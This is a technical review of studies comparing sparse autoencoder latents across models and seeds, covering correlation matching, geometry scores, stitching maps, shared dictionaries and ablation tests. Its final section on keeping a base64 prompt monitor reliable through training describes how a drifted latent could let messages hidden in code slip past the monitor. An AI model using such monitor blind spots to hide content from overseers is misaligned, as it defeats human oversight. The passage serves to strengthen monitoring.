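In an early comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on two one-layer transformers that differed in random seed. They matched each latent from one model to the latent from the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly on the same text. The matched latents were mostly similar, and they resembled each other more than they resembled their own model's neurons, so the similarity can't come from SAE latents simply reproducing neurons that both models shared.

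They also compared how each latent directly changes the scores of possible next tokens. This is easy in a one-layer model, where only a fixed linear map separates the latent from the output. The two comparisons can give different results, as with the pair of PLOS ONE latents. In a deeper model, later layers process a latent's contribution before it reaches the output, so most larger studies have relied on firing patterns alone.

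### A transformer and a model without attention

Wang and colleagues used activation correlation to compare two models with different architectures, Pythia-160M and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Mamba carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token, rather than using attention heads. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text dataset, the Pile. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the activations after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, then ran one million tokens of web text through both models. They scored each Pythia latent by its highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba latent.

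Two further comparisons give upper bounds on the similarity to expect between Mamba and Pythia. One replaces Mamba with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and the other keeps the original Pythia model and changes only the SAE seed.

| Pythia's latents compared with | Mean highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
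| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The average is 0.19 short of a perfect match even when the language model is unchanged. Retraining Pythia lowers the average by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by 0.02 more. Almost three quarters of the total shortfall of 0.26 is therefore present without any change to the language model.

The measured drop in correlation from the Pythia–Pythia comparison to the Pythia–Mamba comparison may be slightly too small. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia latent had about 590,000 possible partners in Mamba but only 295,000 in the other Pythia, and a larger pool tends to raise the highest correlation. Many of the extra candidates probably repeat latents from neighbouring layers, which would limit the effect. The researchers repeated the comparison with RWKV, another architecture that doesn't use standard attention, and found similar but slightly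 lower scores.

As a lower baseline, Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's neurons with their nearest equivalents in Mamba and found almost no similarity. The comparison shows that SAEs reveal a correspondence that isn't visible in the neurons, but it doesn't measure how well latents would match by chance, because neurons are active far more often than latents.

An untrained model would make a better baseline. Xu and colleagues found latents for single tokens in a Pythia model before any training. A latent that fires on every "century" and nothing else will correlate almost perfectly with an equivalent latent in any model that uses the same tokenizer. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but latents that match this closely are mostly single-token latents. Some of these matches might also appear between two untrained models.

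### Which latents find a partner

Wang and colleagues investigated what separates good matches from poor ones by having GPT-4o rate each latent's complexity and consistency from the ten examples that activated it most strongly. The ratings confirmed that simpler latents match better. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no discernible pattern, so their failure to match is weak evidence about whether the models share interpretable features.

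The link with complexity was weaker when only the SAE's seed changed. Complex latents therefore seem to match less well when the language model changes than when only the SAE does. Separately trained models may represent complex properties less similarly, or their latents may differ only in how strongly they fire on each example.

Matched latents tend to sit at similar relative depths. For example, a latent in Pythia's layer 4 most often matches one around Mamba's layer 8. Correlations fall in later layers, where latents are more complex. On average, Mamba's latents match Pythia's better than the reverse, which the researchers attribute to Mamba having more layers dominated by simple latents. A higher average correlation can therefore mean that one dictionary has simpler latents, even if the models are no more alike.

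Models can also have similar latents without performing identical steps of computation. Transformers and Mamba can both continue a repeated sequence, predicting "B" after a second "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Transformers do this with two attention heads, one of which combines each token with the token before it. In Mamba, a short convolution combines the tokens, and the information about "B" enters the model's state one token late. The researchers found this by replacing parts of the computation with values from an altered text. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score for "B" by 8 to 10, while replacing it in most other layers had almost no effect.

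### Comparing the geometry of two dictionaries

Activation correlation treats each latent separately. Lan and colleagues ask whether latents that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other. They pair latents by activation correlation, then compare the decoder directions of the paired latents using two scores that don't require a common coordinate system.

The simpler score is representational similarity analysis (RSA). It measures the distance between every two decoder directions within each model,

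$$D^{A}_{ij} = \lVert d^{A}_i - d^{A}_j\rVert, \qquad D^{B}_{ij} = \lVert d^{B}_i - d^{B}_j\rVert,$$

where $d^{B}_i$ belongs to the partner of latent $i$. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Rotating either space leaves it unchanged.

The other score, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), first discards the dimensions in which the directions vary least. It then finds an axis in each space so that the positions of paired latents along the two axes correlate as strongly as possible, repeats this for further axes, and averages the correlations.

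The main comparisons cover two Pythia models, two pairs of Gemma models and one pair of Llama models. Before scoring, the researchers removed latents that fire mostly on punctuation, spaces or similar tokens. They kept a pair only if the two latents shared at least one keyword among their top five tokens, and dropped cases where several latents matched the same partner. These filters usually left about 20% of the pairs, but left 7% in the Llama comparison.

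The control scores came from pairing the remaining latents at random. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 with the real pairs and 0.009 with random ones, and RSA was 0.195 and 0.0004, respectively. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer of each model never scored significantly above chance.

Scoring higher than random pairs shows that some geometric similarity exists, but not how much. With many pairs, random scores stay close to zero, so even a weak relationship is detectable. An RSA of 0.195 means that the distance ranks in one model account for only about 4% of the variation in the distance ranks in the other. The pairing is also noisy for rare latents, because the researchers used 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models, and a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would be active only about three times.

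As a stricter control, Lan and colleagues collected latents whose top tokens concern a single topic, such as emotions, and shuffled the pairings only within that group. The table gives SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70m compared with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B compared with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Topic | Pythia: latents | Paired | Shuffled | Gemma: latents | Paired | Shuffled |
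|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All the paired scores are significantly above the shuffled ones except for countries in Gemma, where the p-value is 0.07. The shuffled scores rise as the groups get smaller, because smaller sets of points are easier to line up by chance. The 0.83 for 24 emotion latents therefore cannot be compared directly with the 0.59 for 228 time latents.

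### Why similar spaces don't imply the same latents

Suppose one axis in each model places three weekday latents at 1 and three emotion latents at −1. A researcher pairs Monday with Tuesday, Tuesday with Wednesday and Wednesday with Monday, and mixes up the emotions in the same way. The correlation along this axis is still 1, although every pair is wrong. Comparing the score with those of pairings shuffled within each topic guards against mistaking matched topics for matched latents, because the original pairing can score higher only if which latents are paired within a topic affects the score.

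But even correct pairings don't show that the two dictionaries correspond latent by latent, because Lan and colleagues score only one-to-one pairs and discard the rest. If one model's SAE has a single latent for all days of the week and the other has one for each day, all seven will tend to match that single latent, and the filter will remove those matches.

Latents can also fire on the same tokens in both models even if the geometric relations among them are not similar across the models. Lan and colleagues report that a set of pairs with a fairly high average activation correlation, such as 0.6, may have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

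### Carrying an autoencoder across with a linear map

If two spaces have similar geometry, a fitted map might carry a whole SAE from one to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) do this between models of different sizes in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Their maps are affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. For a small model A and a large model B that read the same text, one map goes in each direction:

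$$x_B \approx T x_A + t, \qquad x_A \approx S x_B + s.$$

The second map turns the large model's activation into something the small model's SAE can encode, and the first takes the result back. Substituting both into the SAE gives

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}S\,x_B + W_{\text{enc}}(s-b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_B = T W_{\text{dec}}\,z + T b_{\text{pre}} + t.$$

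This is an ordinary SAE for the large model. Each latent keeps its index but has a new encoder row and decoder direction.

When an SAE is transferred from a small model with 512-dimensional activations to a larger one with 768-dimensional activations, all its new decoder directions lie in a 512-dimensional subspace of the larger space. Its latents therefore can't change the reconstruction in the other 256 dimensions. The fitted maps also omit anything that one model represents but the other doesn't represent in a linearly readable form.

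Further training on the large model can fill these gaps. Chen and colleagues report that starting from a transferred SAE can cut the compute needed to train on the larger model by about 50% compared with starting from scratch. The overall reduction is smaller if a developer has to train the small model's SAE first. As with SAE-Track, some latents may remain in the finished dictionary only because training started from them. Latents also don't all transfer equally well. Chen and colleagues found that latents for meaning and latents for text structure behave noticeably differently, while some classes of functional latents keep their roles.

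How much a linear map preserves depends heavily on the pair of models. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, fitted maps between the middle layer of Llama-3.2-3B and those of nine other models. The mapped activation matched the correct text among 4,096 candidates more than 98% of the time for four of the models, but less than 5% of the time for the other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

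Even the successful maps explained only 35–44% of the variance in the other model's activations. Retrieval can succeed using a small part of the activation vector, but an SAE has to reconstruct all of it, so near-perfect retrieval doesn't mean that an SAE will transfer well.

### One dictionary for four models

Researchers can train one dictionary for all the models instead of fitting a map to a finished SAE. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four developers and use four tokenizers. To line up the text, they took the window-matching method that Jiralerspong and Bricken used for two-model crosscoders and extended it to four models.

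Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share 32,768 latents. For each piece of text, every encoder produces a set of activation values. The method scales each set to the same length, adds the sets together, and keeps the 128 latents with the largest totals, using the same 128 for every model. Without the scaling, Gemma's much larger activations would supply 93% of the total. Half of the time during training, the method selects the latents using only one randomly chosen model's activations, so the finished SAE also works when only one model is available.

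The loss trains each model's decoder to reconstruct that model's activations, both from the model's own activation values and from those of each other model.

The shared SAE reconstructs activations only slightly less well than four separate SAEs. When latents are selected separately for each model, it explains 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for the separate SAEs. The effect on predictions is somewhat larger. Replacing real activations with the shared SAE's reconstructions moved the models' next-token probabilities about 20% further from the originals, measured by KL divergence, than using the separate SAEs' reconstructions did.

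Ognev and colleagues measured agreement on held-out text, with latents again selected separately for each model. For comparison, they matched latents between the separate SAEs after training, by highest correlation.

| Measure | Shared SAE | Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median activation correlation between models | 0.785 | 0.43 | about 0 |
| Top 50 positions in common, for two models | 31.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
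| Latents that all four models select, out of 128 | 59 | not defined | about 3 |

The chance column comes from 100 random shuffles of the shared SAE's latents, in which each latent swaps places only with others that fire about equally often. This baseline is fairer than a uniform random choice because a few very common latents will overlap on almost any text.

The shared SAE still explains 72.5% of the variance when it uses only the latents on which all four models agree, about 59 per token. It explains 74.6% with an equal number of each model's own strongest latents.

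The decoder directions agree less clearly. For latents that all four models use, SVCCA is 0.34, compared with 0.17 when the pairs are shuffled, and RSA is 0.31, compared with 0. Ognev and colleagues call this evidence weaker than that from firing patterns, but it doesn't depend on how the method selects latents.

### An autoencoder in a common activation space

Kim and colleagues align the activations before training the SAE. They use four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families. Each model has one linear adapter that maps its activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and another that maps them back. Small networks shared by all the models refine the coordinates. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models, pulls the models' vectors for the same text together, and pushes vectors for different texts apart.

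The researchers then froze this system and trained one TopK SAE on vectors from all four models, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time. For each pair of models, the number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in either, averaged between 0.59 and 0.61, so about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same.

A fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, scored just as high, even though the SAE had not been trained on it. The researchers had only fitted a pair of adapters that placed its vectors near the average of the other four models' vectors.

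Kim and colleagues compared individual latents by the inputs that activate them most strongly in each model. The median overlap was 0.569, but only among 590 candidate latents, less than 2% of the dictionary. The paper's two illustrated latents, for numbers and nationalities, have overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82, at the top end of that group.

The common SAE reconstructs activations noticeably worse than separate SAEs do. It raised the prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40 nats, while separate SAEs of the same size raised it by 0.06 to 0.13. For Qwen3-4B, the increase was almost six times as large as with a separate SAE. The adapters alone changed the loss by at most 0.043 nats, so most of the increase comes from the SAE. The paper also reports that the common SAE keeps 94–99% of a separate SAE's usefulness, but this scale runs from the separate SAE down to replacing the activation with zeros, which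 raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7 nats, so large relative differences between SAEs look small.

These results also apply only to models that passed a test. Kim and colleagues started with the nine candidates from the linear-map comparison and kept only the four that mapped well. The five rejected models may still have similar features. Ognev and colleagues successfully included a smaller Gemma 3 model in their dictionary, using a later layer where none of their four models had extreme activation outliers. Whether two models look compatible may therefore depend on the layer and on how researchers prepare the activations.

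### Discovered and imposed agreement

Wang and colleagues trained each SAE without any information about the other model, so any agreement beyond chance comes from the models, their common input or similarities in how SAEs learn. The two shared designs reward agreement directly during training, so a high score partly shows that training succeeded.

In the design of Kim and colleagues, the adapters produce most of the alignment between the models. If they mapped both models' representations of a text to the same point, any function of that point would give the same output for both models, including an SAE with random weights. An overlap of 0.6 therefore shows that the adapters place the two vectors close together, but it isn't evidence that both models separately contain the SAE's latents. Running the same comparison with a random SAE would show how much of the overlap depends on the learned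 dictionary.

Selecting latents jointly can have an even stronger effect. Ognev and colleagues also trained SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, on their data. With joint selection, SPARC's median correlation was 0.94, higher than SharedSAE's 0.90. When each model selected latents alone, SPARC's median fell to 0, but SharedSAE's only to 0.785. SPARC's activations still agreed across models on about 7,600 frequently used latents, but most of the dictionary consists of rare latents on which they didn't.

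Letting each model select latents alone during measurement removes the agreement that joint selection forces, but the encoders have already been trained to make similar selections. In an earlier, smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the reward for reconstructing other models' activations, and the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Not all of the remaining correlation can count as discovered agreement, because the models still selected latents together during training.

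Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds have a median correlation of 0.77 when their features are matched by highest correlation. SharedSAE's median between different models is slightly higher, at 0.785. Different models are unlikely to be more alike than a model is to itself. The difference probably arises because the shared dictionary makes all four models use the same division of activations into features, while separately trained SAEs can each settle on a different one.

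The better evidence for common features is that forcing the four models to use the same latents on the same text reduced explained variance by less than three percentage points. The reduction should have been much larger if the models had little in common. Ognev and colleagues then left out each of the four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and a decoder for the missing model. These explained about 98% as much variance as a separate SAE, which also suggests that the models share features.

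This still doesn't show that an SAE trained on the new model alone would learn the same latents. Fitting the new model's encoder is like training thousands of classifiers to predict when the other models' latents fire. Their success means that the new model's activations contain the information, but an SAE trained only on those activations might divide it differently.

Shared dictionaries are also a poor way to count features that only one model has. Ognev and colleagues searched for latents that respond in a single model and found 24, 21 of them in Gemma. As in crosscoders, the loss favours latents that help several models, and the dictionary may fail to reconstruct some features exclusive to one model.

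Imposed agreement is useful to an engineer who wants to move a base64 monitor to another developer's model, as long as the latent fires on the right text. But a researcher making a claim about universality has to distinguish imposed agreement from agreement between separately trained dictionaries.

### Training data and tokenizers

The two studies that match separate SAEs between architectures or model families get very different results. Wang and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.74, while Ognev and colleagues report a median of about 0.45 for their converged SAEs. Noise from SAE seeds doesn't explain the difference, since the two studies' same-model scores are similar.

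| | Wang and colleagues | Ognev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new SAE seed | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Different models | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Training data | Same | Different |
| Tokenizer | Same | Different |
| Layers searched | All | One per model, late |

Common training data could account for much of the gap. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same documents, including the same repeated legal notices, code and citation formats, which may have led them to learn the same narrow features. The comparison between two Pythia seeds doesn't test this, because both were trained on the same data in a different order. The main comparisons by Lan and colleagues don't vary these factors much either, since each pair of models comes from one developer and shares a tokenizer.

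Differences between tokenizers can make it harder to compare activations at the same point in a text, but this was a minor problem for Ognev and colleagues, since 93% of their aligned windows were a single token in every model. Tokenizers can also change what a model needs to represent. A model that receives "1989" as one token doesn't have to assemble the number from "198" and "9", so it may not need latents that track parts of numbers.

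Another possible cause is which layers each study searched. A feature that one model represents in a middle layer and another near the end would match in the first study but not in the second, which examined only one layer per model. Late layers also matched less well in Pythia and Mamba. A further difference is that one study used a mean and the other a median.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training four small models of the same size, one for each combination of two datasets and two tokenizers, and matching their latents across all layers. If changing the data lowered the correlation much more than changing the tokenizer, shared training data would be the better explanation for the high scores between Pythia and Mamba. Evaluating existing models on new text can't replace this experiment. Ognev and colleagues found that agreement hardly changed on Wikipedia,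 which shows that it isn't specific to their SAE's training text, but the models they compared may all have learned from similar web pages during their own training.

### Correcting for autoencoder noise

Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn partly different latents, so the raw match rate between two models understates how much the models share. One correction is to divide the raw rate by the match rate between two seeds on one model. If 63% of latents match between models and 70% match between seeds, the corrected rate is 90%.

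The correction assumes that SAEs relearn shared and exclusive features equally reliably. Suppose two models have 100 features each, 80 shared and 20 exclusive. If an SAE learns each shared feature 80% of the time and each exclusive one 30% of the time, it learns 70 features on average. About 76% of its latents will match those of a second SAE on the same model, and 73% will match those of an SAE on the other model. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimate that the models share about 97% of their features, when they share 80%.

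The example is plausible because complex latents tend to match less well across models and may also be harder for an SAE to relearn. Training several SAEs on each model would reduce the problem. If each SAE has a 30% chance of learning a feature, the chance that at least one of nine learns it is 96%. Researchers could then look for a match for one model's latent in all nine of the other model's SAEs, and repeat the search on shuffled text to see how many matches the larger pool produces by chance.

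Even this would miss some features, since many latents in Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs had no match under any other seed. If such a latent has no counterpart in a second model, that model may still have the feature.

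## Testing a match by intervening on the model

Two latents with similar directions or firing patterns may still affect the model's output differently, because later layers can magnify small differences between them. This matters to anyone who removes a latent to suppress a behavior or amplifies it to encourage one. The direct test is to remove each latent in turn and compare how the output changes.

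A test of a match has to compare the changes that removing each latent causes, not just how much the loss rises. When Stecher and colleagues removed all their persistent latents at once, the rise in loss showed how much Pythia relied on them, but latents with unrelated roles can raise the loss by the same amount.

### Removing a latent and its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* runs this test on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Both split an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch at every layer. The study trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings. It sampled 128 latents from every SAE and paired each with its match in each of the other four, using one-to-one matching by decoder cosine similarity. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

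For a latent $j$ and its match $k$, let $e_j(x)$ and $e_k(x)$ be the changes in the encoder's output on image $x$ when the study removes each latent separately. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum_x \lVert e_k(x) - e_j(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert e_j(x)\rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. A match with the same effect at half the strength barely passes with an error of exactly 0.25, whereas its causal similarity, which is a cosine, is 1. Removing nothing gives an error of 1, so a match with an error above 1 is a worse substitute than no edit.

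The table gives the results on 500 images that the SAEs had not trained on.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Of these, pairs that fail | 208 (41%) | 281 (21%) | 226 (11%) |
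| Latents, of 640, that pass in all four other SAEs | 50 | 211 | 368 |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs above that cutoff failed. On layer 6 of DINOv2, two in five of the matches accepted using the usual cutoff would have been wrong.

Coincidence can't explain the passes, because pairs almost never passed in three controls. When the study replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Shuffling the matches among trained latents also gave a pass rate of 0%. When the second SAE was trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed across two settings.

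A further check shows that a shared decoder direction alone does not guarantee a match. The study copied each SAE, kept every decoder direction and moved the encoder rows to different latents. Each latent then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its counterpart but fired on different inputs, and none of the 640 pairs passed the test.

The settings differ in sparsity as well as in encoder and layer. The SAEs on layer 6 had 552 latents active per patch on average, compared with 76 for the smaller SAEs on layer 11. In a development setting on layer 11 with 6,144 latents, 41% of pairs passed, so halving the width probably accounts for much of the rise to 70%. Every SAE trained on only 4,000 images, and more varied data might have made the latents more reproducible.

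These results come from vision encoders and from SAEs that differ only in seed. The study did not test language models or compare training checkpoints, so its pass rates don't predict how many latents would keep their effects through training.

### Predicting the result at the edited layer

The output test has to run the later layers again for every latent. A cheaper alternative is to compare what the two latents add at the layer where the edit takes place. Latent $j$ adds $z_j d_j$ and latent $k$ adds $z_k d_k$. Since both directions have length one, the squared difference, summed over patches, is

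$$\sum \lVert z_k d_k - z_j d_j\rVert^2 = \sum z_j^2 + \sum z_k^2 - 2c\sum z_j z_k,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine. Dividing by $\sum z_j^2$ gives the layer error,

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $r = \sqrt{\sum z_k^2/\sum z_j^2}$ is the overall strength of the match's activations relative to the first latent's, and the code cosine $\rho$ is the uncentred activation correlation. The error is small only if the two latents agree in direction, firing pattern and strength. The table applies the 0.25 bound to some examples.

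| Example | $c$ | $\rho$ | $r$ | Layer error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cosines at the usual cutoff | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.02 | Fails |
| A fairly close match | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.56 | Fails |
| A very close match | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.176 | Passes |
| One part of a split, with 64% of the energy | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | Fails |
| A general latent that has lost 20% to absorption | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.20 | Passes |

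In the first row, a pair that just reaches 0.7 on both scores does slightly worse than removing nothing. With equal strengths, the product $c\rho$ has to be at least 0.875 for a pair to pass. Even if the two latents fire identically, a decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6.

In the simple models of splitting and absorption, the layer error equals the share of activation energy that the match misses. One part of a split latent therefore passes only if it keeps at least 75% of the original latent's energy. A general latent can stop firing on inputs that account for up to a quarter of its energy and still pass, which may be acceptable when the latent is used to edit the model but dangerous when it is used for monitoring.

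*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compared this layer-error prediction with a rule that uses only the SAE weights. The weight rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71, thresholds fitted on the study's development setting. The weight rule misclassified about 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while the layer-error prediction misclassified about 23 to 34. These error rates are low partly because many pairs are easy to classify. On layer 6 of DINOv2, predicting that every pair fails would be wrong for only 12% of pairs.

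The study fixed the 0.25 bound, the weight rule and the controls with random directions and random training data before measuring the three main settings. It added the layer error and the shuffled matches afterwards. The layer error kept its advantage on 500 new images and on a second sample of latents from the same SAEs, but the study had not chosen it in advance as the method to test.

One planned comparison gave an unclear result. It checked whether the output test's results on two halves of the images matched each other more often than they matched the weight rule's results. The difference exceeded the planned margin in one setting, by a single pair, and in none of the settings on the new images. Running the later layers may therefore add little, for most pairs, to what the two cosines already predict.

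One exception is a pair on layer 11 of DINOv2, which had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select the pair. Only one more block and a final normalization follow that layer, so a close match at a layer can fail at the output even when there is little computation between them.

Screening by layer error is still worthwhile because on layer 6 it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test. Screening may reject some usable matches, but wrongly accepting a pair can lead to an edit with an unexpected effect. A researcher can therefore screen many pairs by layer error and run the output test on those she intends to use.

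### Replacing one latent with several

A pair might fail because the first latent has split and its match is only one of the pieces. To test this, the study also removed groups of latents from the second SAE. One method built a group of up to eight latents, at each step adding the one that brought the group's total contribution closest to the first latent's. The other used ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE.

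| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Up to eight latents | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Weighted sum of all latents | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

Adding the pieces together almost never repaired the failures, which suggests that clean splits did not cause most of them. Among pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or below, at most 11 passed in any setting even with the weighted sum, and the first method usually found no latent worth adding.

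The second SAE may still represent the same information but divide it differently among its latents, as with the rotated latents in a plane. No fixed weighted sum of the rotated latents reproduces one of the originals on every input, because the two sets combine differently from input to input. The failures are consistent with such a difference, but the experiment doesn't identify their cause.

### Swapping latents between layers

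To compare layers in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, Cao and colleagues replace latents in one layer's reconstruction with their matches from another layer, then measure how much variance the reconstruction explains and how well the model predicts text. If the matches play the same role, neither measure should get much worse.

The test often fails to separate good matches from bad ones. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the researchers' own method gave a loss of 3.775, and attribution patching, a baseline that picks the latent with the largest estimated influence on the target, gave 3.785. A language model judged 68.2% of the first method's pairs similar in meaning, but only 8.6% of the baseline's. Between layers 0 and 25 of Gemma, the method with the lowest loss had only 5.2% of its pairs judged similar.

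The test does detect some poor replacements. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, attribution patching raised the loss to 3.955, compared with about 3.80 to 3.81 for the other methods.

Averaging the loss over ordinary text probably hides many errors. If a latent fires on one token in a thousand and replacing it raises the loss there by one nat, the average loss rises by only 0.001 nats. The output error avoids this by dividing by the size of the original latent's effect, so a wrong replacement for a rare latent scores as badly as one for a common latent. A replacement test on language models would be more informative if it normalized the error in the same way and included results for randomly chosen partners.

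### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

A practical way to test a match between models is to check whether something built for one model still works in the other. Chen and colleagues did this by using their linear maps between the activation spaces of a smaller and a larger model to transfer steering vectors and probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations).

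For the probes, they used eight text-classification datasets. They trained a classifier on the one to 50 latents of a Pythia-70M SAE whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They then mapped Pythia-160M's activations into the smaller model's space and applied the same SAE and classifier. On most datasets, the classifier did better than one using random latents, but it did poorly at identifying programming and human languages. After retraining on the same latents, it did almost as well as a classifier using an SAE trained on Pythia-160M itself.

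The retraining result suggests that the latents still carried the needed information but fired at different strengths, so the old weights and thresholds no longer fitted. It also shows that a probe can work even when the SAE reconstructs activations poorly. Before further training, the transferred SAE left 52% of the variance in Pythia-160M's activations unexplained, compared with 17% on its original model.

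Chen and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B for their steering experiments. For each of 20 languages, they computed the difference between average activations on text in that language and on English text. They used this difference as a steering vector to make the model answer English prompts in the target language. The table gives the percentage of responses in that language, first with the model's own vector and then with the vector from the other model. The last row averages their figures for all 20 languages.

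| Target language | 2B, own | 2B, from 9B | 9B, own | 9B, from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The paper's abstract claim that transferred vectors can effectively recover the original performance holds for German and Spanish but not for Czech, and Greek transfers far better in one direction than in the other. In French, the 9B model's own vector works much worse than the transferred one, so a model's own vector isn't always a good measure of the performance that is possible.

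Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text. The researchers fitted their map on web text, where errors in rare languages have little effect on the average error. Base64 is rare too, so a map with a low overall error could still lose the direction the engineer needs. The researchers also found weaker results when steering chat models to follow formatting instructions, and suspect that the map had never learned to handle chat-template tokens.

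A transferred latent can also keep one effect and gain another. In GPT-2 small, one latent makes an attention head focus on the start-of-text token, which effectively switches the head off. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred latent did the same for one head, but it also activated attention. A single successful test therefore doesn't establish that two latents have the same role throughout their models.

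### Keeping a monitor on base64 through training

None of these studies tests a procedure for keeping a monitor tied to one concept while a model trains. The procedure below is an inference from their results, illustrated with the engineer who flags prompts containing base64.

Her monitor only reads activations, so the deciding check is whether it still identifies base64 correctly on labelled examples. Before training resumes, she should collect base64 from emails, source code and web addresses, along with lookalikes such as hash values and random passwords. She should use the same examples at every checkpoint and include enough of each kind to detect a low miss rate. If the monitor catches all 300 examples of one kind, that rules out a miss rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Catching all 30 rules out only a rate above about 10%.

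If she keeps the old SAE, she can first test the old latent on the new model's activations. The probe results suggest that a latent that still separates the two groups may only need a new threshold. She should choose the threshold on some of the labelled examples and measure misses and false alarms on others.

If that fails, or if she trains a new SAE, she should next look for latents, or sums of latents in case the old one has split, whose firing patterns correlate with the old latent's on the same text. Any highly correlated candidate still needs to be tested on the labelled examples. As in the absorption example, a new latent could correlate at 0.89 with the old one yet fail to fire on any base64 in source code, so anyone who hid a message in code would get past the monitor.

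Decoder direction is the weakest evidence for a match. If the activation space rotates between checkpoints, a good replacement can have a low cosine similarity with the original latent. If a researcher reuses the old SAE, the cosine is 1 by construction, whatever the latent now responds to. Direction can help narrow the search after the researcher has fitted and checked a map between the two checkpoints.

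The layer error has the same problem, because it includes the decoder cosine. Setting $c$ to 1 leaves a score based on firing and strength alone. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, this version made 33, 54 and 37 wrong predictions in the three settings on new images, compared with 42, 27 and 28 for the full formula. But the study had already chosen those pairs by decoder cosine, so this simpler score may do worse on candidates that the engineer finds by firing pattern.

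She needs to test the latent's effects only if she also wants to remove or amplify it. The output test doesn't carry over directly, because it kept the later layers fixed and training changes them. If those layers learn to decode base64, removing the same latent might change the output much more than before. A large output error between checkpoints would then reflect a change in how the model uses the feature, even though the latent still represents it. She can test an edit by checking whether it has the intended effect on base64 prompts in the new model without changing the outputs on other prompts.

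If no latent or sum of latents passes on the labelled examples, she should train a simple classifier directly on the new model's activations. If the classifier works on held-out examples, the activations still contain the information and the SAE did not isolate it. She can then try another SAE seed or use the classifier as the monitor.
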